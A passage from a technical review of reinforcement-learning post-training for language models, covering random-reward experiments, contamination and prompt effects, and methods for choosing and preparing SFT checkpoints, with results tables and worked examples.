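| | Cipher | 4.8% | 3.6% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| | Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| | Cipher | 8.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |

Random rewards can therefore improve a model that has not memorised the benchmark, and the model need not be Qwen. Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that random rewards work when a model already has a high pass@k on the task. Most of their results fit this explanation. An exception is SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that they class as unfamiliar to Qwen, where random rewards still raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 10.2%.

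### Adapting to the prompt

A model with a high pass@k but a low score may only need to use its abilities more consistently, and sometimes a different prompt is enough to achieve this. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. This gain required no training and is nearly as large as the one from random rewards.

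Wu, Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed the conversation template. Without it, the model scored about as well before RL as it did after RL with the template. They conclude that much of the apparent gain from RL came from adapting to the template. This explanation is compatible with memorisation, since an unsuitable template could prevent a model from retrieving a memorised answer.

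### Whether stronger models suffer less

Chen, Li and colleagues offer another explanation, which depends on how often a model is already right. Suppose c of the G responses in a group are correct. Their measure of the damage from random rewards is the advantage that correct responses should have received minus what they actually received. On average, this is

c(G − c)/G.

In a group of 16 responses, the average damage, c(G − c)/G, is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if either 14 or two are. Greater accuracy therefore reduces the damage only once a model is right more than half the time. The same formula gives the total that correct responses would have received from accurate rewards, so random rewards remove the whole useful signal on average. The formula can help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

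The experimental results are mixed too. The distilled Llama model improved with random rewards, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model, did not. Shao and colleagues had found that the same Qwen model improved, though slowly. Memorisation could still explain the distilled Llama's improvement, because Chen, Li and colleagues report signs of contamination in both its base model and its teacher.

### Identical rollouts, different gains

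If a model's current accuracy explained everything, two models trained on the same responses with the same rewards should gain about equally. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this with two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. One came from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses to generated arithmetic word problems, and Mao and colleagues assigned the rewards at random. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, with 16 runs for each combination:

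| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Before RL | Mean gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more than the other checkpoint from either set, so part of the difference must come from the model itself. The responses also mattered, because both checkpoints gained more from the mid-training set.

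Random updates can improve a model if it already has a useful ability that is easy to bring out. They will sometimes bring it out by chance, and a model that starts at 13.5% has much more room to improve than to get worse. This would also explain why the results vary so much between runs. Clipping can't be the main cause here, because only about 0.24% of training steps in the main experiments by Mao and colleagues included any token outside the clipping range, and none did in an earlier set of 55 runs.

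Some of what the model learned had little to do with solving problems. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. A later mid-training checkpoint's score on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction apparently prompted a way of responding that random updates could strengthen.

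The scoring rule also affects measured accuracy. In ordinary RL with random rewards, 15 runs finished above 50% when any recognisable answer counted. Under a strict rule that required the answer on its own line in the requested format, all 15 fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero. These models had become better at giving the right number without following the instructions.

Mao and colleagues propose random-reward training as a probe of what a checkpoint could learn. It can show that an ability is easy to bring out, but a poor result is weak evidence of how well RLVR would work. At one mid-training checkpoint, random rewards lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on average, yet all four runs with correct rewards reached at least 98.5%. Accuracy before RL can be just as misleading. Two pretraining checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55.0%.

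### Controls for studies of priors

Researchers should find the best simple prompt for each starting checkpoint before they credit a gain to a reasoning prior. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with RL should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples or told to reason step by step, since neither requires training.

The test problems should be newer than the model's training data or come from a generator. A model can't recall the answer to a newly generated problem, but it may still have practised that type of problem. OLMo-2's mid-training data, for example, included school maths problems similar to those in Mao and colleagues' test. Such practice is a legitimate part of a prior, but researchers should not mistake it for a general ability to reason.

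Results should also hold in several model families, and each starting checkpoint needs its own random-reward baseline with more than one run. At the checkpoint where Mao and colleagues found that random rewards worked best, four of eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, while the other four ended at 17.5% or below.

The same baseline would help interpret the Countdown experiments by Gandhi and colleagues. Running RL with random rewards on their primed models would show whether priming helped the models learn from their successes or just made them easier to improve with any update.

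## Choosing and preparing a checkpoint for RL

Random rewards can reveal an ability that is easy to bring out, but a developer choosing between checkpoints needs to know which will score highest after RL with correct rewards. The score before RL seems an obvious guide. Companies often give SFT and RL to different teams, so the SFT team may hand over the checkpoint that scores best on the team's own tests.

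### Why a high score after SFT can mislead

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this habit by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using over a million GPU hours. The researchers started from Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base. For each model, they varied the SFT, kept the GRPO settings the same, and averaged the scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

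The checkpoint that scored highest after SFT was often not the best after RL. Mistral scored higher after eight passes of SFT over the same examples than after two, but the eight-pass version scored lower after RL. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved quickly during SFT but did worse after RL than models trained on solutions of varied length. SFT greatly improved Qwen3-4B's score before RL, but after RL most of the SFT versions scored no higher than the base model trained with RL alone, and some scored lower.

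In most of the experiments, two passes over half the examples gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. Further passes cause problems because SFT trains a model to reproduce one particular solution to each problem, and every extra pass moves probability towards that solution and away from the alternatives. Accuracy can still rise, since a model that puts most of its probability on a usually correct approach makes fewer stray errors.

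Suppose a model solves each of ten problems half the time. After more SFT, it solves seven of them 95% of the time and the other three 1% of the time. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 67%. But GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and with eight rollouts per problem, the share of such groups falls from 99% to 26%.

### Predicting the score after RL

Kang and colleagues compared three predictors: pass@1, pass@64, and the model's loss on solutions held out from the SFT data. The loss can detect too much repetition because it rises when a model gives a low probability to valid solutions it has not memorised. Each cell below gives the rank correlation with the score after RL, followed by R². A rank correlation of 1 means the predictor put the checkpoints in the right order. R² is the share of the variation in final scores that a straight line explains when it is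 fitted to some checkpoints and tested on the others.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama | 0.75 / 0.57 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.87 |
| | Mistral | 0.78 / 0.29 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 / 0.58 | – | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| | Mistral | 0.70 / 0.73 | – | 0.98 / 0.98 |

Pass@64 ranked the checkpoints better than pass@1 in every comparison. Held-out loss did about as well, but only for checkpoints trained on the same kind of data. When the SFT sets differ, part of the difference in loss comes from the test text rather than the model.

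These correlations use only 10 to 17 checkpoints per row, and the R² values of 0.29 and 0.57 for Mistral both have standard errors above 0.3. Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of the comparison because its scores after RL hardly depended on the SFT. The predictors therefore work for ranking different fine-tuned versions of one model when SFT makes a difference. The table doesn't show whether pass@64 is useful for choosing between a Llama and a Mistral.

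Kang and colleagues suggest discarding any checkpoint that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@64. A developer who needs an estimate of the final score can run RL from a few of them and fit a line to the results. Early progress in RL is a poor guide, because the checkpoint that improves fastest at first may not reach the highest final score.

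### Training a model on its own majority votes

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, propose a test that requires some training. They run RL without an answer key and reward the majority answer, as Rahman and colleagues did in one of their tests. On a large set of problems, performance rises and then falls. The "model collapse step" is the point at which the rewards match the correct ones less than 1% of the time.

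Each update makes the model's most common answer more common. If a model gives the right answer on 40% of its attempts and its most common wrong answer on 30%, training pushes the right answer towards 100%. If those figures are swapped, training pushes the right answer towards zero. A model should therefore train for longer before collapsing if its most common answers are usually correct.

He et al. tested seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. The models that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more on AIME 2024 from ordinary RL. Testing all seven took 1.19 billion tokens with settings chosen to speed up the collapse, while full RL runs took 6.66 billion, about 5.6 times as many.

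Three of the models collapsed within 22 steps, while the other four lasted at least 112. With so few models in two clusters, the test may do little more than separate weak priors from strong ones. He and colleagues also describe the test as needing no correct answers. The training needs none, but finding the collapse step as they define it requires comparing the rewards with an answer key.

They report that the collapse step predicts gains better than pass@k does. This doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, because the comparison used the gap between pass@256 and pass@1, which is the same whether a model goes from 0% to 10% or from 85% to 95%. Pass@k also takes less compute to measure. Drawing 256 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems takes 7,680 responses per model, whereas the collapse test averaged about 24,000 and also required updating the model.

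The collapse test could also underrate a good checkpoint. In the example above, the model that is right 30% of the time but usually outvoted would collapse, even though a 30% success rate is very useful when the rewards are correct. Pass@64 would show that the model can find a solution.

### Adding behaviours that make rollouts more useful

Other researchers try to change the checkpoint. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, begin by working out how one GRPO update on a problem affects performance on other problems. For a small update, the effect is proportional to

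√(α(1 − α)) × (influence of the correct rollouts − influence of the incorrect ones),

where α is the share of rollouts that are correct. The influence of a rollout measures how much making it more likely also makes good responses to other problems more likely.

A good starting checkpoint has to meet two conditions. First, its accuracy has to be in an informative range, because the standard deviation of the rewards is largest when half the rollouts are correct. Second, training on one problem has to improve performance on others. An update does little for other problems if the model's correct and incorrect rollouts influence them in the same way.

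Cen and colleagues tried to improve both by adding three behaviours to the SFT examples. In subgoal computation, the solution works through a complex equation in smaller parts. In information analysis, it gathers the relevant facts before using them. In reflection, it starts on a quantity that it can't calculate yet, notices the problem and goes back. They then ran the same GRPO on models with and without these additions, using computer-generated word problems (iGSM) and arithmetic reasoning problems (PromptBench):

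| Task | Model | Plain SFT, before → after RL | With added behaviours, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.2% → 46.2% | 44.8% → 91.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0% → 57.2% | 59.2% → 89.6% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 29.6% → 31.0% | 40.4% → 64.6% |
| PromptBench | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% → 37.8% | 2.2% → 55.2% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 12.6% → 27.8% | 6.0% → 47.6% |

On PromptBench, the models with the added behaviours scored lower than the others before RL and about 17 to 20 points higher after it, so a developer who chose a checkpoint by its score before RL would have rejected them.

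More data alone doesn't explain the gain. On iGSM, another method shuffled the facts in each problem to produce four times as many SFT examples. Qwen2.5-1.5B trained this way scored slightly higher before RL (46.6%) but reached only 60.4% after it. In measurements on the iGSM models, the added behaviours also led to more problems with mixed results and larger estimated effects on other problems, which supports the theory.

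It is less clear which behaviour matters. Adding any one of the three helped Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Llama gained little during RL without the combination. Subgoal computation appeared in every step of the solutions, whereas Cen and colleagues inserted each of the others with 10% probability. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more reliable arithmetic. The method also requires knowing which quantities the model can calculate at each point, which is easy for generated problems but harder for ordinary mathematics.

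### Finding strategies that suit the task

In *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use a stronger model to choose what to teach. Their "primitives" are ways of reasoning, such as working top-down or recovering from an error, so they are closer to strategies and behaviours than to component skills. The method, Tailor, has four steps.

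1. The model to be trained attempts some of the RL problems.
2. A teacher, DeepSeek-V3, looks at three failures and one success, and writes an instruction for avoiding or repairing such errors. Repeating this produced 25 instructions.
3. The teacher solves a set of problems, following one of the instructions each time.
4. The smaller model learns from these solutions through SFT and then goes through RL.

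Yao and colleagues tested Tailor on iGSM and on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. After the same RL, models prepared with Tailor generally scored higher than models prepared with SFT on the teacher's ordinary step-by-step solutions. They also usually scored higher than models prepared with SFT on solutions showing the four behaviours Gandhi and colleagues identified. The exception was Qwen2.5-0.5B on iGSM, which did slightly better with the four behaviours, perhaps because such a small model could not learn as many ways of reasoning as Tailor teaches.

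Increasing the number of instructions from 4 to 25, with the same number of SFT examples, improved Llama-3.2-1B's result after RL. This suggests that variety helps, although a larger set is also more likely to include the one or two instructions that matter most. Tailor also uses a strong teacher that is given the student's mistakes on the RL problems, so some of its advantage over general-purpose examples may come from that information.

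For both tasks, models trained on entirely correct solutions written by a program improved little during RL. On the logic puzzles, these solutions state whether an assumption leads to a contradiction without showing the steps of the check, so a model can copy the verdicts without learning how to reach them. Program-written solutions are not always a poor starting point, as Cai and colleagues' results on ARC 1D show.

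### Staying close to the pretrained model

Two other methods change how a model learns from SFT examples rather than the examples themselves. Ordinary SFT gives every token equal weight, including tokens the model would rarely write. Training on these can disturb abilities it already has.

An earlier method, DFT, weights each token by the probability that the model currently gives it. This creates a feedback loop, because tokens that start out likely get more training and become even more likely. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the token weights using a frozen copy of the model from before SFT. In PriFT-prob, a token that the copy gives a probability of 0.9 gets 18 times the weight of one that it gives a probability of 0.05.

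The other version, PriFT-mass, is less biased towards easy tokens. It adds up the probabilities of all tokens that are no more likely than the target, and trains on the target only if the total is at least 0.5. If the three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, their totals are 1, 0.60 and 0.25, so the model trains on the target if it is either of the first two but not if it is the third.

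Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same mathematics examples and then trained all the versions of each with the same DAPO settings. These are averages over five benchmarks, before and after RL:

| Model | SFT method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Plain SFT | 17.8% → 32.2% | 50.3% → 61.6% |
| | DFT | 31.4% → 35.2% | 54.2% → 59.1% |
| | PriFT-prob | 31.4% → 38.6% | 63.7% → 66.0% |
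| | PriFT-mass | 32.7% → 39.0% | 64.5% → 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Plain SFT | 23.2% → 42.7% | 55.0% → 70.2% |
| | DFT | 36.4% → 39.6% | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| | PriFT-prob | 36.7% → 46.2% | 63.8% → 70.2% |
| | PriFT-mass | 39.2% → 47.7% | 65.6% → 67.6% |

After RL, PriFT-mass scored 6.8 points higher than plain SFT in pass@1 on the smaller model and 5.0 points higher on the larger one. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT and PriFT-prob had the same pass@1 before RL, but PriFT-prob had a much higher pass@16 and finished 3.4 points ahead.

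The comparison lacks a run that skips SFT. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B-Base had a pass@1 of 29.9% and a pass@16 of 66.4%. Plain SFT lowered both, and even PriFT-mass slightly lowered pass@16. Given what Kang and colleagues saw with Qwen3-4B, RL directly on the base model might have done just as well.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the clipping rule from RL instead. The method divides each target token's new probability by its probability under a recent copy of the model, and stops raising the new probability once the ratio exceeds 1.28. A token that starts at 0.10 can therefore rise to about 0.128 before the copy is next updated. The model can still change a lot over time, but it changes gradually, and its responses stay more varied.

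On six mathematics benchmarks, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 48.0% to 52.4% after plain SFT, and from 47.0% to 53.3% after proximal SFT. It raised Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 40.5% after plain SFT, and from 35.9% to 41.8% after proximal SFT. The models given proximal SFT again started RL lower and finished higher, but both differences were only about one point.

Proximal SFT made much more difference outside mathematics. On an instruction-following test, Qwen scored 73.7% after proximal SFT and RL, compared with 53.9% after plain SFT and RL. Most of that gap existed before RL, so proximal SFT mainly protected an ability that plain SFT damaged.

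### Supplying a strategy through the prompt

A developer can also change the prior without changing the checkpoint's weights, by designing the instructions that accompany each problem during RL. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) calls this prior prompt engineering. If s is an instruction such as "work backwards from the goal", the model samples from π(y | s, x) instead of π(y | x). RL then makes the responses that succeed under that instruction more likely.

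Suppose only one strategy works on a problem, and it succeeds half the time. If the model uses it on 1% of attempts, only about 4% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If the right instruction raises that use to 60%, the model succeeds on 30% of attempts, and 94% of groups contain both correct and incorrect answers.

Sharma describes a case like this in a blog post, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had developed no written reasoning after 256 steps of GRPO training on Countdown. Sharma reports that including a carefully chosen example in the prompt during RL can double the reward and change which reasoning behaviours the model uses. Agashe and colleagues found that examples in the prompt barely helped small models on the 24 game without RL, so the benefit may come from giving RL better attempts to reinforce. However, Sharma tested only one model on one game.

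Prefix tuning replaces the written instruction with a short series of learned vectors placed before the prompt. The developer trains these vectors on examples of the desired strategy while keeping the model's weights frozen, then runs RL with the prefix in place. A prefix can encode a preference that is hard to put into words, and until RL begins, removing it restores the original model. Because prefix training doesn't change the weights, it should be better at bringing out a strategy the model already has than at teaching it a skill it lacks.

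Both approaches can leave the model dependent on the added text. A developer can keep using the prompt or prefix after training, or withdraw it gradually during RL, as Zhu and Han did with their hints. A fair test should also give the starting checkpoint the same prompt.

### Where the recommendations conflict

The methods differ in what they assume a good start is:

| Method | A good start has | Main risk |
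|---|---|---|
| Pass@64 | Many problems that it sometimes solves | Lucky guesses count as solutions |
| Collapse step | Favourite answers that are usually right | It undervalues correct answers in the minority |
| Behavior Injection | Mixed results and examples that help one another | It needs to know the structure of each problem |
| Tailor | Many strategies suited to the task | A small model may not learn them all |
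| PriFT | The preferences it gained in pretraining | It can filter out unfamiliar but necessary steps |
| Proximal SFT | Varied responses and intact general abilities | The gain on the target task may be small |
| Prompts and prefixes | A useful strategy that it can follow on request | It may depend on the added text |

The methods conflict most over unfamiliar steps. Behavior Injection and Tailor deliberately teach the model to write things it would not otherwise have written, such as a remark that it can't calculate a quantity yet. PriFT would give such a remark little weight if the pretrained model assigned it a low probability. For example, if the remark's first word has a probability of 0.02, PriFT-prob trains that word at 2% of the usual strength. Wang and colleagues developed PriFT-mass partly because they recognised a similar problem with specialist knowledge.

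The choice should depend on what the checkpoint lacks, which Qu's tests of complete solutions and separate steps measure. If it can already find complete solutions, PriFT or proximal SFT is the safer choice because these methods help preserve its variety. If it lacks a necessary strategy or skill, staying close to the pretrained model also preserves that gap.

There is a similar disagreement about training on a model's own output, which is easy for the model to learn because it resembles what the model already writes. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a model partly on responses written by an earlier fine-tuned version of it. This gave modest improvements after SFT but poor results after RL, presumably because the responses added little for RL to explore. Kang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the disappointing results of short solutions, which are closer to what the model would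 have written without the training.

PriFT and proximal SFT use a reference model for different purposes, so a developer could use both, even though their advice about updating it seems to conflict. PriFT uses the reference to set how much weight each token gets in training, and Wang and colleagues found that even a little fine-tuning of the reference made those weights less useful. Proximal SFT uses it to limit the size of each change to the model, and Zhu and colleagues found that they had to keep updating it or the model could not learn enough.

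Zhu and colleagues treat high token entropy as a sign that a model has room to explore. Yao and colleagues found that entropy stayed high in some models that earned lower rewards. They suspected that it reflected superficial variation in wording, which Wu and colleagues had seen in ProRL. Pass@k is a better check of whether a model has room to explore, because rephrasing a failed approach doesn't raise it.

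### High pass@1 or a steep pass@k curve

Suppose a developer can afford RL on only one of two checkpoints. They have these success rates on 100 new problems:

| Checkpoint | Success rates | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 problems at 95%, 10 at 20%, 50 at 0% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| B | 20 problems at 60%, 60 at 20%, 20 at 0% | 24% | 70% | 80% |

A is clearly better without RL. But with groups of eight rollouts, only about 22 of A's 100 problems would give GRPO a mix of right and wrong answers on the first pass, compared with about 70 of B's. If RL only made each model more reliable on problems it can already solve, A could reach at most 50% and B at most 80%. B would beat A's best possible score once it averaged more than 62.5% on the 80 problems it can solve.

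B is therefore the better choice for a long run, provided that its successes are not lucky guesses and its failures are not caused by a bad prompt or a tight token limit. If there is only enough compute for a short run, A is safer, because B starts 16 points behind. Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared a similar pair, a forward-only checkpoint and a mixed one, and the mixed checkpoint finished well ahead despite starting ten points lower.

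The results from Wang and colleagues show that the checkpoint with the steeper pass@k curve does not always finish ahead after RL. Before RL, plain SFT had lower pass@1 and pass@16 than DFT on both models but gained more from extra attempts. After RL, plain SFT was 3.1 points ahead on Qwen3-8B-Base. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it gained 14.4 points to DFT's 3.8 but still finished 3.0 points behind. Choosing the checkpoint with the higher pass@16 would therefore have been right only on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. When two checkpoints are this close in pass@k, it is worth running RL from both, with more than one seed, until the faster starter has levelled off.
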